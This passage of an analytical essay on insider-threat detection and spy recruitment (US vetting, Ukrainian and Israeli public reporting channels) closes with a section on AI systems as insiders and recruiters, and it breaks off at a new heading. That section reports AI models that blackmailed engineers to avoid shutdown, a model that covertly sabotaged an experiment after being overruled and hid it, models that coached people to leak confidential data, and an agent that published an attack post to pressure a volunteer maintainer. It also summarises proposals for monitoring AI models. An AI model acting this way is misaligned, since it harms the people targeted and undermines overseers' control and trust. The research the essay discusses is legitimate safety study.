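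An undercover FBI agent then posed as the foreign government's representative. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* describes video of Laatsch writing notes at his desk, tearing them off the pad and stuffing them into his socks. On May 1 he left a thumb drive with nine documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia. He told the agent that many of them had each taken 40 to 60 minutes to copy by hand. The FBI arrested him on May 29, after he sent more than 20 further documents.

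Laatsch pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026. Under the plea agreement, he will recommend at least 11 years in prison and prosecutors will recommend no more than 18, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. The court is due to sentence him in January 2027.

The table compares what each check could plausibly have shown about him.

| Source | What it could have shown |
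|---|---|
| Computer monitoring | Which documents he opened, but no printing or electronic copying |
| Continuous vetting | Probably nothing, since he said he did not need money |
| Contact reports | Nothing, unless he reported his own offer |
| Polygraph | Perhaps an admission, if he had taken one that spring |
| Office cameras | Notes going into his socks, if someone was watching |
| The foreign government | His offer and his identification cards |

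Copying by hand evaded the controls that look for printing and removable drives, but it did not hide his reading. Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that agencies should compare each person's activity with their past activity, since fixed rules may miss someone whose job gives them unusually broad access. That comparison might flag an IT specialist who suddenly spends an hour at a time reading finished intelligence reports.

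Nobody outside the government can tell whether the agency's monitoring would have caught him. The copying that prosecutors describe took place after the FBI had identified him, when investigators wanted him to continue. The retired CIA officer Christopher Burgess notes in ClearanceJobs that it is also unclear whether the video came from an ordinary camera or one placed to watch him.

The agency's program may not have noticed Laatsch, but investigators kept the case hidden from him. He told the undercover agent that it would be hard to open a case on him without his knowledge, because someone would have to change his permissions and he would notice. By then the FBI had been investigating him for about two months.

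He was caught largely because the country he approached exposed him. Burgess compares him to Jonathan Toebbe, who offered US Navy nuclear secrets to Brazil in 2020 and was exposed in the same way. A hostile government would have had no reason to alert the FBI, so a volunteer who wrote to one might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### When an unreported contact becomes evidence

A reporting duty can help investigators even when people break it. An employee's silence about a foreign friend means very little unless the employee had a duty to report the friendship. When there is such a duty, investigators who discover the friendship through travel records, messages or an interview can ask why the employee didn't report it.

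In the exfiltration study, 42 of the 83 people had failed to report a foreign association as required. This figure includes associations with their handlers, so it partly reflects that spies do not report the people they spy for. If 5% of honest clearance holders also had an unreported contact, such contacts would be about 10 times as common among people like those in the study. Because spies are so rare, an unreported contact would still be only weak evidence of espionage, though a good reason to ask questions.

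How someone omits a contact matters. Forgetting to update a report about an old classmate is a common mistake, but Benjamin Bishop listed his girlfriend on his form under a man's name, which is unlikely to have been an accident.

A failure to report is also stronger evidence when the rule is clear. If thousands of honest people fail to report exchanges of "personal information" because they don't understand the term, investigators can infer almost nothing from any one person's failure. A duty limited to a few recognizable events, such as an offer of money from a stranger, would produce fewer reports but make an unexplained failure to report more suspicious.

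An agency can act on a failure to report without proving that anyone spied. It can suspend the person's access while it investigates, and a court-martial can convict a service member of not reporting, as happened to Clayton Lonetree. This power is useful when the evidence of espionage is secret or incomplete, but it can also lead officials to punish a paperwork mistake because they suspect something worse.

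### How cases come to light, and what auditors have found

Jaros and colleagues found that in 32 of the 83 cases someone had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. Twenty-one people had told someone other than a handler or accomplice, usually a friend or colleague, about what they were doing. The study does not break down the cases by how investigators first learned of them.

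Reports from other people therefore played some part in at least 28% of the cases, though it is unclear how many of those reports started an investigation. The rate of reporting among those who noticed, 23 out of 32, looks surprisingly high given the earlier evidence on coworkers. It is probably inflated, because the study relied on public sources, where witnesses who kept quiet are less likely to appear. The study gives no count of people exposed by a computer alert or a record check, and it mostly covers the years before the 2011 order.

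Official audits don't fill this gap. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to oversee vetting at seven agencies. It found that 63% of them were inaccurate or incomplete, and that only 14% of those on continuous vetting were accurate and complete. The audit tested the statistics rather than the alerts, so continuous vetting may be more reliable than the statistics about it, but officials can't show that with such poor data.

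Improvement has been slow. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the director's office had carried out one of the 14 priority recommendations GAO had made by May 2025. The computer system that the vetting reforms depend on is due to be finished in fiscal 2027, but GAO found its schedule unreliable.

A better test would be to stage harmless examples of suspicious behavior, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. An agency could have a few volunteers copy marked documents by hand and see whether anyone noticed. This would give it a detection rate for at least one kind of theft.

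### False suspicion and privacy

Because spies are rare, most people these checks flag are innocent. An alert can harm them even if nobody accuses them. In September 2026, an industry representative told officials that unresolved continuous vetting alerts had kept some employees from changing positions, according to ExecutiveGov. DCSA said it was collecting more information on how it resolves alerts, and that it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned.

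The programs also give a small group of officials an unusually full picture of their colleagues' lives. Defenders can reply that cleared employees agree to monitoring and that the standards limit who may see the records. That is a fair answer for activity on a classified network, where nobody should expect privacy, but it is less convincing for polygraph results and disciplinary files. Laatsch's case also shows that the people who run the monitoring may misuse their position.

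Insider-threat programs pose a particular risk to whistleblowers, even though the order forbids the programs from trying to detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. In the logs, an employee who gathers documents for an inspector general may look much like one who gathers them for a newspaper or an embassy. An analyst may learn the employee's purpose only after investigating, and by then the analyst knows who the employee is.

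### Employees with foreign ties

People with relatives or friends abroad have more contacts to report and more travel to explain, so these programs burden them more, even if officials treat everyone alike.

*An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) covered 976,858 people in the US Navy department's security program, including Marines, civilians and contractors. It compared how often members of each group lost access, had an incident report filed against them or faced an unfavorable clearance decision. It found no conclusive differences by race, ethnicity or gender, apart from one result for American Indian and Alaska Native women. Country of birth also made no difference among the 551,352 service members.

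This is good evidence against a large bias in final decisions. Lo and colleagues suggest that standard procedures and the absence of race from the files may explain the result. They did not test whether some groups wait longer for a decision or face different kinds of allegations, but they recommended studying both questions. Foreign ties seem most likely to matter by causing delay, since they give an investigator more people to check. Someone can still lose a job if a favorable decision arrives a year late.

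The evidence on scientists of Chinese descent is more worrying, though most of it concerns university researchers without clearances. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department accused several academics of hiding ties to Chinese institutions. The FBI arrested one of them, MIT engineering professor Gang Chen, in January 2021 over an application for an Energy Department grant. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after Energy Department officials indicated that he had not been required to disclose the ties. His case shows the danger of treating an omission as evidence when the duty to disclose is unclear.

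Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower, though even shares half as large would mean a serious loss to American science.

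Defenders of the initiative argued that it responded to a real campaign by the Chinese government. When the Justice Department ended it, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said that a review had found no sign of racial bias in its cases, but that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Defenders can also point out that investigators examine family and cultural ties because foreign services often look for recruits who have them.

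The exfiltration study gives this argument some support. Of the 57 people whose citizenship history is known, 17 were naturalized, probably a higher proportion than in the defense workforce. But the other 40 were born American, and Russia was the recipient about twice as often as China. Jaros and colleagues found no demographic profile except that nearly all the offenders were men. Foreign ties can be a reasonable basis for asking about a specific contact, but they are a poor basis for choosing whom to suspect.

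Nextgov proposes hiding employees' names from analysts until the behavior alone justifies an inquiry. This would remove some bias, but details such as frequent visits to relatives in Chengdu would still make an employee's background fairly obvious.

Unequal suspicion can also reduce the number of useful contact reports. An employee with cousins in China may be more likely than most to hear from a Chinese recruiter, and may be the first to realize what the recruiter wants. If such employees believe that each report adds to a file against them, they have good reason to report only what they think the agency will find out anyway.

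## Public reporting channels against mass online recruitment

Contact reports, vetting and monitoring apply to people whose employers have secrets to protect. Russia and Iran also recruit people who know no secrets. Their recruiters message large numbers of strangers in Ukraine and Israel, offering small payments for small jobs such as photographing a street or carrying a package. Most recipients have no clearance, security briefing or security officer to call. The Ukrainian and Israeli governments have therefore asked the general public to watch for approaches, though in different ways.

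### Small jobs from strangers

The first task is often trivial. In Ynetnews' *Small jobs, quick cash*, the legal reporter Gilad Cohen says that Iranian handlers may start by asking someone to hang flyers and later ask them to set vehicles on fire. According to The Times of Israel's *Ashkelon man indicted for allegedly spying for Iran*, one Israeli had to leave a cigarette packet with a note inside in a trash can, and buy a bottle of arak and leave it somewhere else. Such errands have no intelligence value, but they show the handler who will follow instructions for money, and they give the recruit something to hide.

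The pay is usually low. One soldier received $21, according to Fox News' *Israeli police say Iran using WhatsApp, Facebook, blackmail to recruit spies*. The man with the arak, however, earned $4,225 in cryptocurrency over several months.

A former Mossad official told Iran International that for Tehran, even a 1% success rate from a thousand recruitment messages is worthwhile. At that rate, ten people would accept. The other 990 could all report the sender's account without doing much damage, because Telegram can only block it once. As in the earlier model, reports matter only if investigators use them to find the handler or the people who accepted.

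They may not have long to do so. The Washington Institute's *Spy Versus Spy*, an analysis of Iranian plots in Israel, found that some murder plots were under way within nine days of the first recruitment. In Ukraine, the first errand may be the attack. In LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026), Olena Semykina, an adviser to the acting head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), describes two teenagers, aged 15 and 17, who were carrying a bomb in the Ivano-Frankivsk region. The handler tracked them by phone and detonated the bomb when they reached a station. One died and the other lost both legs.

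SEAD 3's conduct-based trigger would miss most of these offers, because nobody asks for protected information.

### Ukraine's "Burn the FSB-man" chatbot

Semykina says that Vladimir Putin approved a plan in 2023 to enlist as many people in Ukraine as possible, and that Russian recruitment for arson and bombings has grown considerably since then. The recruiters look for teenagers, the elderly, and people with drug, alcohol or gambling problems who need quick money.

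In December 2024 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched a chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man," after Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The SBU put it on Telegram because Russian recruiters use that app most, according to the agency's *SSU calls on Ukrainians to report attempts of recruitment*. People can therefore report an offer in the app where they probably received it. In a few clicks, they give the network the recruiter used, the target they were asked to attack, and the recruiter's phone number or nickname. If the SBU stores each answer separately, its analysts should be able to match reports about the same recruiter fairly easily.

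The SBU received more than 500 reports in the first few days, according to dev.ua, and over 5,000 by late April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). By February 2026 the total had passed 18,000. The monthly rate barely changed, from about 1,200 until April 2025 to about 1,300 over the next ten months.

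The effect of the reports is much less clear. Euromaidan Press credits the chatbot with helping the authorities detain more than 600 people over 18 months, but the chatbot had existed for only about four of those months. In its 2026 campaign notice *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’*, the Security Service of Ukraine counts over 300 Russian acts of sabotage and terrorism so far that year. The agency says that it and the police solved 249 cases and prevented 84, but doesn't say how many of these began with a report from the public.

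The clearest success came from a report to a police officer rather than through the chatbot. SBU and police officers visit schools and universities to explain how recruiters work, and they hand out flyers with personal phone numbers that students can call at any hour. A few days after a visit in the Ternopil region, a student who had received an offer went to a juvenile police officer. Semykina says the student's report prevented a crime and identified the handler. The visits may work partly by giving students someone to go to, much as clearance holders have a security officer.

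A reporting chatbot is of little use to people who think they are already helping the authorities. Recruiters get elderly people's contact details from pharmacy data, call them posing as officers of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), and give them a "mission," such as placing a package under a soldier's car. After his arrest, one military pensioner could not believe that he had been working for Russia. Other impostors use threats. The SBU's *SSU warns* describes handlers who demand that victims pay to "evade" prison.

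Russian intelligence also runs fake Ukrainian government pages that harvest their subscribers' data, according to Zoria (2026), *Russia is stepping up fake Ukrainian government pages as bait*. It has copied the chatbot too, according to UNN's *Burn" the FSB agent" effectively*. Anyone who reports to a copy tells Russian intelligence that a target has refused, and possibly who the target is. Ukrainian officials advise people to reach the chatbot only through the SBU's own pages. The SBU also says that it never sends official documents through messaging apps. This rule is useful to pensioners because they can apply it without judging whether a caller sounds honest.

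### Iranian recruitment in Israel

The first Iranian case to draw wide attention in Israel came in September 2024, when police arrested Moti Maman, a 72-year-old from Ashkelon, over an alleged plot to assassinate senior leaders including the prime minister. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) reviews the dozens of arrests since then.

The counts are hard to reconcile. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, counted 25 people indicted for spying for Iran in 2025 and 120 incidents thwarted. In February 2026, Cohen counted 35 indictments with about 60 defendants over two years. In May, police told Fox News there had been just over 20 cases and 40 to 50 suspects in a year and a half. By July, they cited indictments in more than 60 cases, according to Israel National News' *Israel recruits rabbis to counter Iran's spy recruitment campaign* (2026).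 Some of these figures count people and others count cases, and they may not all cover the same police units, so they can't be used to measure growth. But even the lowest is high for Israel. A police superintendent said such arrests over previous decades could be counted on two hands.

New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, says that none of the 70 or more people arrested had access to classified information. That seems too strong, because prosecutors have accused a reservist of giving an Iranian contact the locations and operating procedures of Iron Dome air defense batteries. Still, most of those arrested seem to have been young people short of money.

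Many of the freelancers who wrote for fake consultancies did not know whom they were working for, but the Washington Institute found that in 25 of 31 plots involving Israelis, the participants knew or suspected that they were working for Iran. Israel Hayom's *Thousands of Israelis receive text messages from Iranian Intelligence* (2025) describes handlers who introduce themselves as Iranian intelligence and offer money. Teaching people to recognize an approach will not help much when recruiters identify themselves.

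A case from December 2026 began less openly. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* describes an indictment of five people in their late teens and early twenties. An acquaintance in Ukraine offered one of them surveillance work, supposedly on people suspected of theft or infidelity. That recruit brought in a soldier, who brought in two more people. The first recruit received $400 for one job, watching the home of a researcher who studies Iran. When the handler asked for photographs of an airport, one defendant told the others that this was clearly Iranian espionage, and another replied, according to the indictment, that they should ask for more money.

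The soldier also asked a woman he knew in Eilat to film the coast near a naval base. She saw that it was a military site and refused. She is not among the five defendants, and there is no sign that she told the authorities. Those who run a public reporting channel most need to persuade people like her to report, since they want no part in the scheme and know something useful about it.

### Israeli warnings and the risk of coming forward

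The Jerusalem Post reported that the Israeli government launched the campaign "Easy money, heavy price" in July 2025, warning that spying for Iran could bring up to 15 years in prison. A video described in Cyprus Mail's *National advertising blitz urges Israelis not to spy for Iran* (2025) shows a father eating with his family, followed by a caption about 5,000 shekels, roughly $1,500. A year later, security officials asked prominent rabbis to warn their communities as well.

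Israelis have received mixed instructions about reporting. When thousands of them got a text message in December 2025 inviting them to work for Iranian intelligence, the National Cyber Directorate told them to ignore it, block the number and not forward it. People who got suspicious phone calls were told to hang up, block the number and report it, according to JNS's *Israeli authorities probing Iranian calls offering pay for espionage missions*. In 2026 the police and the Shin Bet told the public to report approaches immediately, according to JNS's *Amid war, Israel Police, Shin Bet warn citizens against spying for Iran*. Ignoring a mass text is sensible, since investigators learn nothing new from the thousandth copy, but being told to do so may lead people to ignore personal messages too.

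Reporting is harder for someone who has already replied. In December 2025 Tzvika Brot, the mayor of Bat Yam, near Tel Aviv, said that several dozen residents might be in contact with Iranian handlers. He urged them to come forward so that the city and the security agencies could "try to turn back the clock," according to Ynetnews' *Bat Yam mayor warns residents of suspected Iranian recruitment attempts*. The authorities opened a confidential WhatsApp line, according to JNS's *Shin Bet warns Bat Yam residents of Iranian spy recruitment*. Brot said that at least ten students at a respected high school, in another city taking part in a similar effort, admitted to having been in contact with Iranians. If he is right, many more people have been in contact than have been arrested, and some will admit it to someone outside the police.

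Brot implied that people who admitted contact would face lighter consequences, but as a mayor he does not decide whom to prosecute. China's law, by contrast, specifies when officials may spare someone who confesses. The Shin Bet does give some people a warning call, but it reports these calls together with arrests and interrogations, so outsiders cannot tell how often a warning is followed by no further action.

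In January 2026, strangers contacted a journalist in Jerusalem on social media and asked him to photograph streets and ultra-Orthodox demonstrations. He suspected they were Iranian recruiters and went to the police cyber unit. By his account, reported by The Jerusalem Post, officers detained him on suspicion of contact with a foreign agent and held him for several days of questioning. He said he was never sure the strangers were Iranian and often gets such inquiries in his work. A court released him without conditions, and prosecutors have not charged him.

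A gag order covers the case, and investigators may have had grounds for suspicion that are not public. Even so, the story gives anyone who has exchanged a few messages with a recruiter a strong reason to delete them and say nothing. Contact with a foreign agent is also the most common charge in these cases, so the messages that would make a report useful may be evidence against the person who reports them.

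Recruits who deceive their handlers or do only small tasks seem to have little protection from prosecution. The man with the arak allegedly sent his handler false coordinates. Two brothers allegedly took about 100,000 shekels for false information, including military documents forged with AI. Their lawyer argues that they did Israel no harm, but prosecutors charged all three men. Elimelech Stern, a 21-year-old who posted notices and moved packages, was sentenced to three years in prison. According to Hidabroot's *Shin Bet Issues Rare Warning After Iran Recruits Israelis Inside Israel*, the court found that he suspected early on that his handler was a foreign agent but carried on. A clear promise of leniency for anyone who stops and reports at that point might have persuaded him to do so.

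### How the two approaches differ

Reporting is easier in Ukraine than in Israel. Ukraine has one national chatbot and a short hotline number, 1516, run by the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU, or SSU in English), while Israelis have had to choose among the police, a city hall, a school official and a local WhatsApp line. Officials in both countries promise confidentiality on at least some channels. The SBU's *SSU launches new hotline number*, for example, guarantees it. Confidentiality protects people from the recruiter and the neighbors but not from prosecution, and neither country has specified in its appeals what will happen to someone who has already done a job for a recruiter.

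Ukraine's security service, the SBU, tells citizens that they "must report" offers of easy money for dubious tasks, but it mentions no law or penalty, so this reads more like an appeal than a legal duty. Israeli officials also urge people to report, and threaten only those who cooperate with recruiters.

Israel's publicity campaign mainly tells people what they could lose by accepting. In the earlier model of the target's choice, this makes accepting less attractive but doesn't make reporting more attractive than staying silent. Ukraine's campaign also warns people against accepting. The SBU says that handlers kill their own couriers, and UNN's *Don't burn your own, “burn” the enemy* shows the campaign using that danger as a reason to report. Ukraine's approach seems better suited to getting information, although Israel's may be enough to stop some people from replying.

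### What the number of reports can show

A rise in reports can have several causes. Suppose that in one year recruiters approach 10,000 people, 10% of those people report it, and others file 1,000 mistaken reports. The table shows three ways the total number of reports could double the next year.

| | Approaches | Share reported | Real reports | Mistaken reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
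| First year | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| More approaches | 30,000 | 10% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| More awareness | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| More noise | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

An agency that checks its reports can recognize the last case, because the share of real reports falls from half to a quarter. To tell the first two increases apart, it needs to know how many people received an offer, which it could estimate with an anonymous survey.

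The SBU has not said what share of its 18,000 reports were useful, but Russia's public hotline suggests that the share could be small. The FSB received almost 147,000 calls in 2025, and nearly 16,000 of them (about 11%) contained significant information, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s FSB Says Tip-Offs Climbed to Almost 150K in 2025* (2026). That hotline takes tips of every kind, so the chatbot, which asks specific questions about one subject, may well get a larger share of useful reports. Genuine reports can also contain little new information. When more than 100 Israelis reported Iranian approaches in late 2024, most named profiles that the security services already knew, according to i24NEWS's *More than 100 Israelis report Iranian recruitment attempts*. Those reports could still show which profiles were active and whom they were contacting.

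Neither country has published a comparison with similar people whom its campaign did not reach, so it is unclear whether the chatbot reduced sabotage. Ukraine could fairly easily learn more, because its officers visit only some schools and universities in each region. If the SBU chose at random which schools to visit first, it could compare reports and arrests among their students with those among students at schools still waiting for a visit.

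### Public channels and workplace duties

A public channel can reach people before any workplace rule applies to them. Marta Velazquez, for example, was under no such rule when Cuba recruited her. A student, a retiree, or a parent who finds odd messages on a child's phone can report through a chatbot. A public channel also brings reports from the whole country to one agency, whereas American contact reports go first to individual employers.

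An employer can do more for each person than a public reporting channel can. It can brief employees on the approaches they are likely to meet and give them a security officer they know, who is harder to impersonate. That officer can notice a slowly developing friendship that nobody would think to report to a chatbot. An employer can also penalize a failure to report or treat it as a warning sign, but that failure means almost nothing when millions of people have received the same message and the government has told them to ignore it.

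## Inducements from AI systems and the evidence so far

An AI inducement is a benefit that an AI system offers a person, on its own initiative, for an act the system's developers or operators have not authorized. In every recruitment described so far, the offer came from a person or a government. If a criminal tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to bribe a clerk, the criminal is the recruiter and the agent is a tool. But if the operator only asked the agent to get a permit approved, and the agent offered the clerk money, the offer would be an AI inducement.

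Writers on AI and insider risk have mostly studied cases in which the AI system itself is the untrustworthy insider, rather than cases in which it offers inducements to people. The two problems are easy to confuse because both involve an AI system acting against the wishes of the organization that uses it. But they call for different defenses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

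### The AI system as insider

Paul Martin, a former head of Britain's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, first made a brief case that AI poses an insider risk in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*. Their longer paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer 2025), defines a human insider as a person whose potentially harmful conduct breaks the trust an organization placed in them, and points out that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person."

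They propose adapting the checks that organizations use on people. Before giving an AI system access, an organization would test its honesty and resistance to manipulation. It would also read the system's model card, which describes its purpose and test results and is rather like a CV. A body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems, similar to criminal records. After deployment, the organization would monitor the system and stop it from gradually accumulating access. Models from different vendors could also check one another's work, as coworkers might.

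Peer reporting may work better among AI systems than it has among people. Coworkers rarely report one another, partly out of loyalty, and a monitoring model has no friendships to protect. But models trained on similar data could share blind spots, which is a good reason to use several vendors. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also lists protecting another model among the unauthorized aims that AI systems pursue in simulations.

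Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, takes up the same problem in a memo to the US government. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, report that the Pentagon's AI platform has more than 1.3 million users and that AI models now run on classified networks. Most insider-threat rules nonetheless refer to "a person" or "personnel," so they may not cover the models. The memo recommends three measures:

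- adversarial tests of each model in the setting where it will work
- continuous monitoring that reports and blocks unauthorized actions
- further controls that limit the harm from a model that gets past the tests and the monitoring

It also asks the government to specify which behavior disqualifies a model from access and how to revoke that access quickly.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which seems too strong. An agency can test a model with the same temptation a thousand times before trusting it, which it cannot do with a job applicant. But a flaw in one copy of a model is probably present in every copy, whereas Aldrich Ames's spying did not mean his colleagues were disloyal.

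### The AI system as recruiter

When the AI system is the recruiter, it tries to get a person who has access to use that access. Testing and monitoring the system can still help, but the person also knows about the offer and can report it. Neither set of recommendations asks employees to report such offers.

The two problems can overlap. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI system might persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming that it cannot do its job otherwise. The system would then be an insider that had, in a small way, recruited the manager to help it become a more capable insider.

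Training can leave a model acting toward goals its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Human help could be useful to a misaligned system whether or not the system is conscious. Many actions require a body, a signature, proof of identity or a permission that only an employee holds. AI systems still have little direct control over physical objects. Martin and Mercer expect robots and drones to narrow this gap, but paying a person to act is simpler.

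An AI system owns no money, but its operator may give it a payment account, and some agents have tried to earn money themselves. *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), in the magazine Human Resources Director, covers an experiment by the British mathematician Hannah Fry with an agent called Cass. The article presents it as a case of bad incentives, so the setup may have given Cass a reason to raise money. Still, an agent that can earn money for its own survival could presumably also pay someone to help it survive.

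Useful work would be harder to recognize as an inducement. Assistants routinely write code and reports for people, and this help is an inducement only if it is conditional on getting something in return. If an engineer's assistant finishes her overdue report and then requests wider permissions, she may see nothing unusual, since assistants often need permissions to do their work.

An AI system can offer status and companionship through conversation alone. These may matter more than money to some people, since money was the main motive for only a minority of the recent spies in Herbig's study. An AI system could also promise protection or influence once such systems have more power. The recipient could not enforce that promise, but a foreign service's recruits cannot enforce promises of payment either. People who expect AI to become very powerful would probably take such a promise most seriously,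 and many of them work on AI.

Finally, a system might appeal to its own welfare by asking someone to save it from deletion. This is a borderline case of inducement, because the person gains only the feeling of having done right. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inducement and coercion from persuasion and deception. It defines persuasion as changing beliefs or values through argument, and deception as creating a false belief. By these definitions, an appeal to welfare is persuasion, and also deception if the system's account of its condition is false.

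Real approaches often mix these methods. Bu, who recruited the Chinese researcher Zhang, combined gifts with a false identity. But the distinction still matters for judging the evidence on AI systems, because most of it concerns threats or false beliefs and little concerns offers.

### Simulated tests

The best-known tests involve blackmail. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave AI models from several companies fictional jobs and access to sensitive information. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The people and companies were invented, and *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's report on the tests, said at the time that the company had seen no such behavior in real deployments. One model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when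 it stated that it was being tested. This is a reason not to dismiss the results as play-acting, though what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behavior.

These tests show that a model can identify a person as an obstacle and use information to change what that person does. A model that can work out what an engineer fears could probably also work out what he wants. But threats are only indirect evidence of AI inducements. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against the original blackmail behavior.

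Lynch and colleagues' own study, from summer 2026, comes a little closer to recruitment. They ran simulations with 14 models from six companies and describe four kinds of failure: secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabeling transcripts, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. In the last, a model that could not or did not disclose something itself steered a person toward disclosing it. That is the relationship between a recruiter and a recruit, but the researchers describe coaching rather than an offer of anything in return.

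The results on secret sabotage varied widely between models. In one scenario, an AI agent objected to an experiment at an AI company, and its managers told it that the decision was final. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Twenty runs per model is a small sample, since a behavior that occurs in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 20. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

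The researchers say they were searching for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some, so the rates don't predict how often models would do these things in real workplaces. The tests are further limited as evidence about recruitment because another AI model plays the people. They can show what a model would say to a coworker, but not whether a real coworker would go along with it.

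### An escalation channel for AI agents

Gomez's *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (October 2025) reused Anthropic's blackmail scenario to test a reporting channel for AI agents, with 10 models and about 66,600 runs. With no safeguard, the agents resorted to blackmail in about 39% of runs on average. The rate fell to about 1.2% when they could escalate the matter through a channel outside management's control that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. It fell to about 0.9% when the agents also received a compliance bulletin by email.

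This is a very large drop, from roughly 390 cases of blackmail per 1,000 runs to 12. A plausible explanation comes from the earlier model of the target's choice, in which making reporting more attractive works better than punishing silence. The channel gives an agent facing replacement a delay, which is much of what it could hope to gain by blackmail.

The AI system was the insider in this experiment, so the results are little guide to how people would respond to an AI recruiter. The channel also resembles a grievance procedure more than a contact report, because the agent discloses its own conflict with the organization rather than an approach by someone else. The experiment tested only one scenario, and in a real company the guaranteed pause would be disruptive if agents could delay any decision that conflicted with their goals. Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence that an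 idea from personnel security can change how AI agents behave.

### Agents that pay people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands and online tasks. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. The agent seems to have hired the person without being specifically instructed to. But keeping the beer stocked was presumably part of its job, so the payment was not an AI inducement.

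Few listings on the site are such clear examples of an agent hiring a person. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on February 20, 2026. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had come through software connections instead of the website. The true share of automated listings could be higher, because a program can also operate a web browser. But people can use software connections too, so some of the 99 may not have come from AI agents. The median price was $25 per worker.

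Some of the listings asked for help with fraud or with getting around identity checks. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the abuse they could document to people using the site's tools for their own purposes. They have only suggestive evidence of agents going beyond what their operators wanted. An account named "Cursor Agent" posted parts of a coding job, and one named "Clawdia" posted an urgent delivery. Neither task sounds sinister, and a person may have been behind each.

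Agents look rarer in a later count. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from May 31, 2026, nearly all on RentAHuman. Only 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, and those came from 20 displayed names. Among them, 75% asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of listings labeled human. This difference would fit the idea that agents hire people for what they cannot do themselves, but YeckehZaare noticed it only after looking at the data and treats it as a hypothesis.

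The site's labels are also unreliable. In the February listings, its data marked 300 of 303 requesters as human, including every one that had used a software connection. A worker therefore cannot easily tell whether a person or a program is paying, much as freelancers for the fake consultancies could not tell who their client was.

It is unclear whether much money changes hands. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups, but in the February data, 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed that nobody had filled them. The title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) suggests that a reporter who looked for work on the site earned nothing. Agents therefore have the means to pay strangers, but the market is still weak evidence of how they would use those means.

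### An agent that attacked a volunteer

The clearest real case of an agent pressuring a person also dates from February 2026. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a long post attacking him, apparently to shame him into accepting the change.

The maintainer wrote publicly about this, and the agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator says they told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, supervised it very little, and did not review the post before it appeared. A file describing the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down." The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. The agent's account is now inactive.

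The maintainer estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are one man's estimates, though he based them on a detailed comparison of the timing and writing style. The operator had an obvious interest in denying responsibility, and nobody has published complete activity logs.

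This was coercion, since the agent offered the maintainer nothing. The operator gave the agent its goal of getting code accepted, but apparently not its method. The maintainer was an unusually good witness because he recognized the pressure at once, had nothing to hide, and knew how to preserve the evidence. Someone who had accepted a favor from an agent would have had less reason to write about it.

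### People who acted for a chatbot

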